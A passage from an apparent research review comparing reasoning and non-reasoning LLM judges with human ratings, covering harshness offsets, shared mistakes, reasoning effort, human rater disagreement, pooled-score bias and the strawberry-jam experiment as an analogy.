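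The researchers compared these classifiers with three fast, lower-priced LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The LLM judges reason before answering and return a short explanation with each rating. All five judges received the same criteria and no scored examples. The texts came in nine panels, seven of which mostly have ordinal ratings with three to five levels. The human reference is the average of the raters' scores, rounded to a whole level.

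The table shows exact agreement with the human reference on the seven ordinal panels, in percent. The last column shows how often one human rater matches the rounded average of the others.

| Texts | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 51.4 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED) | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
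| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED) | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 | – |
| Answers to lay questions (LFQA) | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 55.4 |
| Topical-Chat replies (USR) | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| PersonaChat replies (USR) | 56.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 72.6 |

Jev did about as well as the LLM judges on most panels. Of the 21 comparisons between Jev and an LLM judge, 16 showed no significant difference. Jev was significantly behind in four, three of them against Gemini, and significantly ahead in one. Some panels are small, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't always mean equal performance. Only six comparisons were precise enough to rule out a gap of 5 points or more.

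The QWK results are similar. On single chatbot turns, QWK was 0.42 for Jev and between 0.37 and 0.39 for the LLM judges. On the learner essays, it was 0.15 for Jev, 0.13 for Luna, 0.16 for DeepSeek and 0.29 for Gemini. Jev rated all nine panels in 29 seconds for about 6 cents, while Gemini took 16 minutes and cost $20.59.

The Decider was significantly ahead of all three LLM judges on ELLIPSE and HelpSteer2, and behind in five of the six comparisons on the FED panels. Its lead on HelpSteer2 may not mean much, because its training data included HelpSteer2 ratings. Exact agreement is also a poor measure on HelpSteer2, because a judge that always gave the most common rating would reach 60.0 percent, more than Jev or any of the LLM judges.

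Jev writes nothing, yet it was mostly not far behind the LLM judges, which suggests that written reasoning is not the main source of their accuracy. But these are different models, and TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data. Jev may make up for the missing reasoning with better training for this kind of task. A cleaner test would compare the Decider with Qwen3.8-27B, the language model that Perplexity adapted to make it, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not run that model as a judge.

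### The same harshness with and without reasoning

The classifiers also help test whether written reasoning makes judges harsh. A judge that writes an analysis may list faults and then mark the text down for each one. If this were the main cause of harshness, a judge that writes nothing should be more lenient.

The table below gives the offsets in levels. The last two columns give the average QWK for Jev and the three LLM judges, first with one another and then with the human reference.

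| Texts | Jev | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Decider | QWK, between judges | QWK, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | −1.25 | −1.28 | −0.77 | −1.16 | −0.46 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single chatbot turns | −0.37 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.49 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | −0.56 | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.52 | −0.64 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Assistant replies | −0.33 | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.39 | +0.09 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
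| Answers to lay questions | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Topical-Chat replies | 0.00 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.16 | +0.09 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| PersonaChat replies | −0.36 | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.33 | −0.39 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Jev and all three LLM judges were harsher than people on every panel except Topical-Chat. The Decider was harsher than people on only four of the seven panels. Jev was about as harsh as the LLM judges without writing anything, so reasoning cannot be necessary for this harshness. Reasoning could still add to it, since an LLM judge might be more lenient with reasoning switched off.

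The offset was large on the learner essays. For grammar, Luna gave 192 of the 258 essays a 1 and Jev gave 149 a 1, while the two human raters gave a 1 only once in 516 ratings. Nearly half of the ELLIPSE averages fall halfway between two levels, and rounding them up makes every judge look harsher, but even against the unrounded averages, Jev's offset was −1.01 and Luna's was −1.04.

Most of this error comes from where the judges place texts on the scale, not how they rank them. On ELLIPSE, the overall ratings of Jev and the three LLM judges had Spearman correlations of 0.62 to 0.72 with the human overall score. Moving each of Jev's ratings up one level would raise its exact agreement from 13.4 to 50.4 percent, nearly as high as a human rater's. Across the 31 criteria that allow a comparison with human raters, the judges fell furthest behind the raters where their offsets were most negative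 (Spearman's rho was 0.92). This relation disappeared when the researchers shifted each criterion's ratings by the best whole number of levels, using the other texts to choose the shift for each text.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may follow conventions missing from the written criteria. Graders of learner essays, for example, may not expect flawless English for a high mark. The ELLIPSE criteria given to the judges may have made this worse, because they described level 5 for every trait as "native-like facility", while the original rubric used that phrase only for the top overall score. The LLM judges' prompt also told them to choose the lower level when a text contradicted itself, but Jev never received that instruction, so it can't explain Jev's harshness.

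### Shared mistakes

On all seven panels, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. A shared offset would produce some of this pattern, and so would noise in the human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch looked for agreement beyond a shared offset by counting how often an LLM judge repeated Jev's exact wrong rating.

Suppose people gave an essay a 4 for vocabulary and Jev gave it a 2. If Luna gives a 2 to half of the other essays that people rated 4 for vocabulary, we would expect it to repeat Jev's mistake about half the time even if the two judges' errors were unrelated. This expected rate accounts for Luna's usual harshness on such essays. For Jev's 12 most confident mistakes on each panel, the expected rate was 50.3 percent, but the LLM judges repeated the mistake in 242 of 252 cases (96.0 percent).

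The LLM judges' written reasoning hardly ever led them away from Jev's most confident mistakes. Many of these mistakes concern texts on which the human raters had disagreed, so some may be reasonable readings. The LLM judges also repeated 86.5 percent of the Decider's most confident mistakes, compared with an expected 47.9 percent, although on ELLIPSE they repeated no more than expected.

Reasoning may have little effect on how much judges agree with one another. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the verdicts of five leading models on 100 moral scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha between the models was 0.781 with instant answers and 0.789 with thinking, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the models chose between only two verdicts, so the comparison could not measure how far apart judges' ratings are on a scale.

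### Putting the question differently

The form of the question can matter more than the choice between these LLM judges. In the main comparison, Jev chose one level from a list. It can also evaluate each level description separately and return an average level, which the researchers rounded. On single chatbot turns, rated on three levels, the second method raised Jev's exact agreement from 56.2 to 66.7 percent and shrank its offset from −0.37 to −0.16. The three LLM judges differed from one another by less than 3 percentage points in exact agreement.

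Jev used the middle level for 11.2 percent of the ratings when it chose from the list and for 29.1 percent when it evaluated the levels separately. Individual human raters chose that level for 26.5 percent of their ratings, and 32.6 percent of the rounded human averages fall on it.

Evaluating the levels separately produced different probabilities, and those accounted for most or all of the gain. Averaging did not help: the rounded average of the probabilities from the list gave 55.4 percent agreement, slightly less than choosing the most likely level. Wang and colleagues found the average much more useful, but they did not round it.

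### More reasoning effort

Rao and Callison-Burch also reran the three LLM judges with reasoning effort set to high. In the table, changes in accuracy are relative to the original runs, which used the judges' default settings. Changes in reasoning and cost are relative to medium effort, apparently the default for Luna and Gemini. DeepSeek's default was probably closer to high, so they also ran it at medium effort.

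| Judge | Reasoning tokens | Cost | Accuracy, all nine panels | Accuracy, seven ordinal panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 1.8 times | +25% | 0.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemini | 3.0 times | +108% | +0.5 points | +0.7 points |
| DeepSeek | 1.5 times | +33% | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

Three judges were each compared at high and default effort on nine panels. Accuracy rose at high effort in 12 of the 27 comparisons and fell in 15. Only one change remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, a gain of 2.5 points for Gemini on the learner essays. Without that panel, Gemini's overall change was slightly negative.

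High effort changed many individual ratings, but for two of the judges, Luna and DeepSeek, it changed about as many as repeating the default run did. When the researchers repeated Luna's default run on a sample of texts eight days later, 83.6 percent of the ratings matched the original, compared with 83.7 percent for the high-effort run. DeepSeek's figures were 80.4 and 78.9 percent. Gemini was much steadier, at 97.0 and 94.0 percent.

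At high effort, the LLM judges were still harsher than people on the same six panels, and on all seven they still agreed more with one another than with people. Replacing each judge with a higher-priced model from the same company changed neither result.

None of the LLM judges ran without reasoning, so these results don't show that it is useless to a judge. If the first few steps of reasoning help most, an experiment that starts at medium effort would miss the benefit. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison of low and medium effort on a two-verdict task also had no condition without reasoning.

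*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) does include a no-reasoning setting, at least for the GPT models. GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 with low effort, then hardly changed at higher effort. Gemini 3 Flash, whose lowest setting is minimal reasoning, improved from 0.713 at that setting to 0.782 at medium effort, then levelled off. Such a plateau would explain why Rao and Callison-Burch found so little difference between medium and high effort.

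Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, did not follow this pattern. They scored worse with low reasoning effort than with no reasoning and recovered only at medium and high effort, which suggests that a little reasoning can be worse than none for a weaker model. Across all the models, higher effort significantly improved accuracy. But Cohen's kappa counts a miss of one level the same as a miss of four, so it is unclear whether reasoning also made the remaining errors smaller or changed their direction.

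### Reasoning and ordinary models on translations and summaries

In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that had no training for reasoning, using both as judges of summaries and translations. Three of the reasoning models are smaller models that learned to reason from R1. The judges rated summaries from SummEval using G-Eval's prompts. For translations, they were instructed to list errors and their severity, and the score was derived from that list.

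Each cell of the table gives the reasoning model's correlation with human ratings first and the ordinary model's second. The figures for summaries are Kendall's tau averaged over four qualities, and the figures for translations are Pearson's r.

| Reasoning and ordinary model | Summaries | English to German | Hebrew to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | 0.351, 0.399 | 0.364, 0.490 | 0.398, 0.394 | 0.441, 0.512 |
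| R1 Llama 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315, 0.375 | 0.421, 0.590 | 0.365, 0.420 | 0.451, 0.522 |
| R1 Qwen 32B and Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.355, 0.393 | 0.388, 0.521 | 0.338, 0.390 | 0.465, 0.519 |
| R1 Llama 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174, 0.228 | 0.310, 0.476 | 0.325, 0.335 | 0.410, 0.421 |
| o3-mini (high effort) and GPT-4o mini | 0.337, 0.346 | 0.577, 0.410 | 0.421, 0.435 | 0.568, 0.487 |

R1 and the three models that learned from it did worse than their ordinary counterparts in 15 of 16 comparisons, and did better by only 0.004 in the other. OpenAI's o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o mini on two of the three language pairs, but this result is hard to compare with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek is known to have built R1 from V3, while Larionov and colleagues only assume that GPT-4o mini is the closest equivalent of o3-mini.

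The translation results show the effect of adding trained reasoning to a structured analysis, not to a bare score, because the prompt made the ordinary models list errors too. For the R1 family, the trained reasoning apparently made the ratings worse. In the researchers' example of poor reasoning, R1 found two minor faults of wording and structure in a translation and rated them as more serious than they were.

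More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's ratings of translations but not of summaries. From low to high effort, its correlation rose from 0.471 to 0.577 for English to German and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese to English. For summaries, it was 0.335 at low effort and 0.337 at high effort. This may be because looking for errors in a translation takes more reasoning than rating a summary.

R1 was much better than V3 at judging whether summaries were consistent with the source article (0.565 against 0.331). Step-by-step reasoning should help here, because a judge can check consistency one statement at a time. But only one other reasoning model improved at judging consistency, and o3-mini did far worse than GPT-4o mini (0.242 against 0.430).

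These correlations do not measure ordinal error, but Larionov and colleagues did relate each judge's absolute error to the length of its reasoning. For o3-mini at high effort, longer reasoning went with slightly smaller errors (correlations of −0.156 on summaries and −0.118 on translations). The stronger correlation explains only about 2 percent of the variation in error, and both were weaker for R1. Reasoning length also varies with the text being judged, so the result cannot show that reasoning longer about the same text would have brought a judge's ratings closer to people's.

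Reasoning length was more closely related to the score itself. For o3-mini at high effort, the correlation on translations was −0.474, so the model wrote more about translations it rated worse, probably because they had more errors to discuss.

### Switching thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested each of three small Qwen 3 models with thinking on and off, which avoided comparing reasoning and non-reasoning judges that differed in other ways. Each model read two chatbot answers from RewardBench and chose the better one. Each pair appeared in both orders so that a preference for the first answer could not distort the results.

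For the largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters, thinking raised average accuracy over the four categories from 79.1 to 89.7 percent. The gains were largest on mathematics and code (77.1 to 96.1 percent) and on a set of difficult chat answers (60.1 to 78.8 percent). Thinking added one point on ordinary chat answers, where the judge was already right 95.1 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that CoT helped small judges choose between two texts but made them worse at scoring one text at a time.

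In the study's only direct comparison between rubrics and thinking, rubrics did better in one category, safety. There, the 4-billion-parameter judge was right 95.3 percent of the time with a rubric and no thinking, and 87.7 percent with thinking and no rubric. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 84.5 and 71.7 percent. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety depends on a specific policy, which the rubric spells out. But the smallest judge could not use the rubric, which lowered its accuracy from 47.8 to 44.0 percent. In the other categories, thinking did better than rubrics for all three judges. The published results don't include thinking combined with a rubric.

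A choice between two answers has no levels, so these accuracies show nothing about ordinal error.

A model's strength may affect how much it depends on reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested how consistent judges' verdicts were with and without a written explanation. On difficult comparisons, removing the explanation made weaker models such as Qwen3-30B much less consistent, while some strong ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. The test measured consistency, which does not guarantee that the verdicts were correct.

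### When thinking made moderation worse

Thinking lowered performance on a text classification task. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) asked models to find every kind of violation in an online post, such as insult, racism and graphic violence. They measured performance with macro F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over all categories, so rare violations count as much as common ones.

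With thinking on, DeepSeek-v3.1's macro F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.47, and GLM-4.5's fell from 0.58 to 0.52. DeepSeek's coverage, or how completely it found the violations in a post, fell from 0.86 to 0.63, and it took seven times as long per post. The violation categories have no order, so F1 measures missed and mistaken labels, not ordinal error.

The way Dong and colleagues made the reference labels may exaggerate DeepSeek's loss. Three models, including DeepSeek-v3.1 itself, labelled the posts, and a person decided only when all three disagreed. DeepSeek may have scored well without thinking partly because it was repeating labels it had helped to set. GLM-4.5, which was not one of the three, lost less.

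Dong and colleagues conclude that reasoning can be counterproductive when a model has to follow strict rules. This conclusion fits their other task less well, in which the prompt states which behaviour a particular website forbids, and these rules can conflict with what a model has learned to consider harmful. With thinking on, DeepSeek's F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.65, while GLM-4.5's fell from 0.57 to 0.55.

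## Ratings on which people themselves disagree

Most of the experiments so far combined several people's ratings into one reference score, which makes sense if the raters were all trying to measure the same thing and some made mistakes. But raters also disagree for good reasons. One reader may take a crude joke as banter between friends and another as an insult, without either misreading the instructions. A model's rating can then be close to the reference score without being close to any individual rater's.

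### The average, the majority and the spread

Suppose four people rate the toxicity of a joke 1, 1, 5 and 5. The table compares their ratings with three scores a judge might give.

| Judge's score | Average squared error | Average absolute error | People it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 of 4 |

If two people rate a joke's toxicity 1 out of 5 and two others rate it 5, a judge that answers 3 has the lowest squared error but matches none of the ratings. The mean absolute error is two levels for every score from 1 to 5, and there is no majority. If a fifth person rated the joke 1, the majority score would be 1 and the average 2.6, but two of the five people would still have given it the highest toxicity rating.

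Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. If two people rate a joke 1 and two rate it 5, its average is 3, the same as for a joke that all four rated 3. A judge that matched the averages perfectly would give both jokes a 3. To match the spread of ratings for the first joke, the judge would have to return a distribution with half its probability on 1 and half on 5. That distribution also has a mean of 3, whereas a judge that puts all its probability on 3 is two levels away from every human rating of that joke.

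The right target for the judge depends on how the scores will be used. A company comparing two chatbots over thousands of replies may need only average ratings. A moderator deciding whether to remove a post needs something closer to the majority view, and also wants to know which posts people would disagree about, so that a person can decide those. Since CoT narrows the distribution of a judge's own ratings, one might expect it to do the most damage where the spread of ratings matters.

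### Predicting disagreement

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a more complicated result in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, though they used yes-or-no labels, not ordinal ones. People had labelled Gab Hate Corpus posts as hateful or not, labelled GoEmotions posts for positive, negative and ambiguous emotion, and indicated which chatbot replies from HelpSteer2 they preferred. The models received the annotators' guidelines and estimated what share of people would say yes.

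The researchers compared ordinary chat models, with and without CoT, with DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models that had learned to reason from it. The models came in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The table shows results on disputed texts, where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. Each figure is the average distance between the estimated and the actual share, so 0.20 means an average error of 20 percentage points.

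| Models | Chatbot replies | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, direct | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Ordinary, CoT | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| Reasoning models | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |

CoT brought the ordinary models' ratings closer to people's on all five sets. The gain was much smaller when the prompt included five labelled examples, and on two sets CoT then moved the ratings slightly further from people's. The reasoning models did worse on every set than the ordinary models did with CoT, with or without examples.

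Ni and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning significantly harms predictions of disagreement. They report that on disputed texts, reasoning models came closer to people than ordinary models did in only 18 percent of comparisons. That figure probably depends on which ordinary models they used. In their table, the reasoning models beat the ordinary models without CoT on four of five datasets, but lost to them on four of five when the prompt included examples.

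None of these estimates is good. A model that answered "50 percent" every time would miss by at most 17 points on the disputed texts, which is better than any average in the table. But such a model couldn't identify which texts are disputed, so Ni and colleagues also used random samples of 1,000 texts and correlated the predicted variance with the real one. If p is the share of people who say yes, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when they split evenly. For hate speech, the average correlation was 0.363 for ordinary models with CoT and 0.374 for reasoning models. For chatbot replies, it was 0.177 and 0.136, respectively. The reasoning models were slightly ahead on the other three sets. Overall, they found disputed texts about as well as the ordinary models did, but they had trouble estimating how evenly people had split.

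CoT can improve these estimates even when it narrows a judge's distribution, because the models were asked about other people's ratings. If 60 percent of people call a post hateful, a judge that is certain the post is hateful matches the majority but misses the other 40 percent. Running the judge repeatedly doesn't capture that disagreement very well either. In 95 percent of 120 comparisons, asking for the share directly predicted the variance better than sampling ten labels. Sampling was usually better at finding the majority label, and when it was used, reasoning models did this better than ordinary ones in 62.5 percent of comparisons. The method or model that is better at predicting the majority label may therefore be worse at predicting how much people disagree.

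To see why the reasoning models did poorly, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart V3 made different predictions. In 85 percent of them, R1 concentrated on the guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. One would expect this after training on problems with a single right answer, though 40 cases are few and the researchers picked ones where the models differed. *CLASH* (2025), which had reasoning models judge serious dilemmas from several people's perspectives, found that their reasoning showed more early commitment to one view when it ended in a wrong answer than when it ended in a right one.

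Human labels helped more consistently than reasoning did. Two small language models, trained on thousands of texts to predict the share of people who said yes, beat the best large models on the disputed texts from HelpSteer2 and on all the emotion sets. The large models did better on the disputed hate speech.

These results may not carry over to ordinal scales, where disagreement depends on how far apart ratings are as well as how often they differ. Ratings of 2, 2, 4, 4 and of 1, 1, 5, 5 both split people evenly, but the first set has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. A model could correctly predict an even split without predicting how far apart the two halves are.

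### Reasonable explanations for the wrong labels

Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, tested whether reasoning could shift a model's own judgements of emotion and morality towards those of a particular group of raters. Six models labelled texts with seven groups of emotions or with six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. A text could have several labels, and the labels had no order, so the study didn't measure ordinal error. The models, which included Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now outdated.

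Every prompt contained labelled examples. In the CoT version, each example also came with an expert's written reasoning for its labels, which gives a model much more guidance than "think step by step". On morality, CoT did no better than the labelled examples alone. On emotions, the smallest model improved greatly, while the best models hardly changed. The test used only 100 texts from each collection, so it could have missed a small benefit.

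Chochlakis and colleagues then scrambled the examples so that the labels and reasoning no longer matched the texts. This should change a model's answers a lot if it learns from its examples, but the larger models' answers changed surprisingly little. The answers they gave with correct examples were closer to those they gave with scrambled examples than to the human labels. The researchers conclude that CoT draws out a way of reasoning the model already has, and that the examples do little to correct it.

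Two experts judged whether each explanation was relevant and plausible, without asking whether it was correct. They found 99 percent of the GPT-4o model's explanations reasonable on morality and 95 percent on emotion, and even with scrambled examples, 81 and 89 percent. The models routinely missed sarcasm and then gave sensible explanations of the literal meaning. So a reader who finds a judge's explanation convincing has learned very little about whether the raters would have agreed with the score.

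Later results give more reason to think that a judge can learn a group's standards. Zhang and colleagues' refined guidelines and Xiong and colleagues' analysed examples both brought newer models' ordinal ratings closer to human ones. But a better match with pooled scores doesn't show that a judge has learned where people disagree.

### When models agree with each other

Reasoning can bring models closer to agreement on a moral question without necessarily settling it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026) found almost no change in overall agreement between five models when thinking was switched on. But on the 21 scenarios out of 100 where the models had disagreed without thinking, the average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 with instant answers to 6.7 with thinking. Krippendorff's alpha on these scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23.

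This is weak evidence that thinking makes models agree more. The p-value of 0.026 is not significant after correction for the number of tests in the study, and the confidence interval for the rise in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36. The way the scenarios were chosen also favours an increase. Repeated runs of the same model sometimes gave different verdicts, so some of the original disagreement must have been chance, which tends to disappear on a second attempt whether or not the models think. The remaining 79 scenarios started at perfect agreement, so agreement on them could only stay the same or fall.

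The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the models' answers moved closer to people's. If people are evenly split on a dilemma, five models that converge on one answer have moved closer to half of them and away from the rest. Thinking changed the models' stated ethical framework, such as utilitarian or deontological, in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios and their verdicts in 1 to 9 percent, so much of the visible effect of reasoning was on the justification.

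### How pooling flatters a judge

Pooled human scores can also make a judge look better than the people it is meant to imitate. Suppose three people rate a text 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives it a 3. The judge matches the median exactly, while two people picked at random from the three differ by 1.33 levels on average. The judge has an advantage because its score is compared with the median, in which individual quirks partly cancel out, while each person's score is compared with another person's. If we compare each person with the median of the other two, the average distance drops to 1 level.

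In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) made this correction on three software engineering benchmarks with ordinal ratings. Six people had rated how well 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write when they change code, explained the reason for the change. Nine people had rated how readable 124 pieces of code were, and three people had rated each of 1,163 summaries of code. The table shows ordinal Krippendorff's alpha for the judge that did best in each original study.

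| Texts | Judge and pooled score | Humans with each other | One human and the others' pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, all | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, most disputed half | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Code readability, all | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Python summaries' content, most disputed 12% | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The judge beats the people in every row if we compare the first two columns of figures. The last column gives a fairer comparison, in which the judge does worse than the people on commit messages and readability overall, but neither gap is statistically significant. Its lead on the disputed commit messages shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06, which isn't significant either.

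The fairer comparison does not help with the summaries, because with three raters only two remain to form the pooled score. He and colleagues instead had one of the three raters act as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human "judge" led by 0.39, and GPT-4-turbo led by 0.30 in the same test. Two raters must agree poorly on texts selected for their disagreement, so anyone whose scores played no part in the selection will look good by comparison. GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead is therefore not evidence that it rates hard cases better than people do.

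The study didn't compare CoT with direct scoring. Comparing the two prompts on the same pooled scores avoids this mistake, since both are measured against the same reference. The mistake matters when a researcher claims that a judge, with or without reasoning, agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch avoided it by comparing each human rater with the average of the others. Newer models don't remove the problem. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached 0.60 to 0.64 on the full set of commit messages, below the 0.75 of the original judge, GPT-4.

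For cases where a single figure is necessary, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which compares the judge with individual raters and gives disputed texts less weight. For text i, let Cᵢ be the average distance between two human raters, Dᵢ the average distance between the judge and a rater, and Rᵢ the average distance between a rater and a score drawn at random from all the human ratings in the benchmark. The weight of the text is

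wᵢ = max(0, Rᵢ − Cᵢ)

and the measure is

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Cᵢ)

A judge no better than random scoring gets 0, and one as close to the raters as they are to each other gets 1. For the joke with ratings 1, 1, 5 and 5, C is 2.67. If all five levels are equally common in the benchmark, R is 2, so the weight is 0 and the joke doesn't count towards the score. That seems fair to a judge that has to give one number. But a judge that recognises the split gets no credit for it, so HCA can't replace a measure of the spread.

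### Five jams

People can also get worse at rating when they have to give reasons. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five brands of strawberry jam that experts had already ranked from good to bad. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote down why they had chosen their university subject. According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who made a teaching video about the experiment, the experimenter then threw the written reasons away, and a second experimenter, who didn't know which group each student was in, collected ratings from 1 to 9.

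The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had. In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Students who analysed their reasons, and others who evaluated every attribute of every course, also made choices further from expert opinion than students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler propose a different explanation for each kind of analysis. Looking for reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, even if it had little to do with the first impression. Evaluating many attributes makes opinions more moderate, so the options seem alike. Both effects could plausibly occur in an LLM judge. A judge that has to write an analysis may give too much weight to faults that are easy to name, and one that goes through strengths and weaknesses in turn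 may choose ratings near the middle of the scale. With CoT and the rubric alone, Xiong and colleagues' judge overused the middle of the scale, which looks like the second effect.

The jam experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. As The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out, students may have adjusted their ratings to fit the reasons they had just written, in case someone checked for consistency. Most also tasted all five jams before writing, so they had to explain the flavours from memory. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. That sample is too small to prove anything, but a model judge that can reread the essay while writing its reasons is more like those five students than the others.

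The students rated how much they liked each jam, so a student who preferred the one that experts ranked last wasn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons does not by itself show harm, though they argue that harm can follow. Disagreement is easier to count as error for LLM judges, because their task is to match other people's ratings rather than report their own taste, but which people they should match is still an open choice.

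### From people to models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this kind of finding to predict where CoT will fail. If putting thoughts into words makes people worse at a task for a reason that also applies to models, such as the limits of language, then CoT will probably make models worse too. The prediction doesn't apply when the reason is one models don't share, such as a small working memory.

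They tested six tasks on which verbal thinking had hurt people, and CoT clearly hurt the models on three:

- Deciding whether a string of letters followed the same hidden pattern as 15 examples. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 64.4 percent.
- Picking out a face seen earlier from five similar ones. All six models tested got worse, and GPT-4o fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent.
- Learning labels for ten vehicles when an obvious rule was right only 80 percent of the time. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list with direct answers and 12.5 with CoT, because it kept returning to the rule.

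The results on the other three tasks were mixed. CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from about 53 to 94 percent on one dataset, but made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water.

The last task, choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features, is the most like rating an essay, and CoT mostly helped with it. When the best apartment was well ahead of the others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 81 percent of the time without CoT and 95 percent with it. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with CoT, though often because it failed to return an answer. Liu and colleagues explain that the models could look back at every feature and add up its importance, which people working from memory could not do. People may not actually choose better when something distracts them from deliberating. The MIT Press Reader reports that many researchers failed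 to reproduce that finding, and that an experiment with almost 400 participants found no such advantage.

The apartment task also doesn't test agreement with human taste. GPT-4o had rated how much each feature would matter to an average tenant, and the "best" apartment was the one with the highest average, so a model could reach the right answer by adding up the ratings. People rating how engaging a story is have no agreed list of features to add up.

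Liu and colleagues also tested whether their method finds failures better than chance. They compared their 50 results with random sets of 50 drawn from 378 earlier comparisons between CoT and direct answers, and none of 100,000 such sets had as large an average loss. The test treats the 50 results as independent, although they come from only six tasks, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, chance alone does not explain large losses on three tasks across several models.

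None of the six tasks asks for a rating on a scale or repeats the jam experiment, so applying the jam result to LLM judges is still an analogy. The vehicle task may be the most useful part of that analogy. When the researchers explicitly told GPT-4o to match the licence plates, which identified each vehicle, its performance with CoT rose to the level of its direct answers. CoT had hurt performance because the model was reasoning about the wrong feature, and telling it which feature to use was enough to fix this. A rubric can give an essay judge the same kind of instruction, but a joke that people rate 1, 1, 5 and 5 may have no single feature that an instruction could name.
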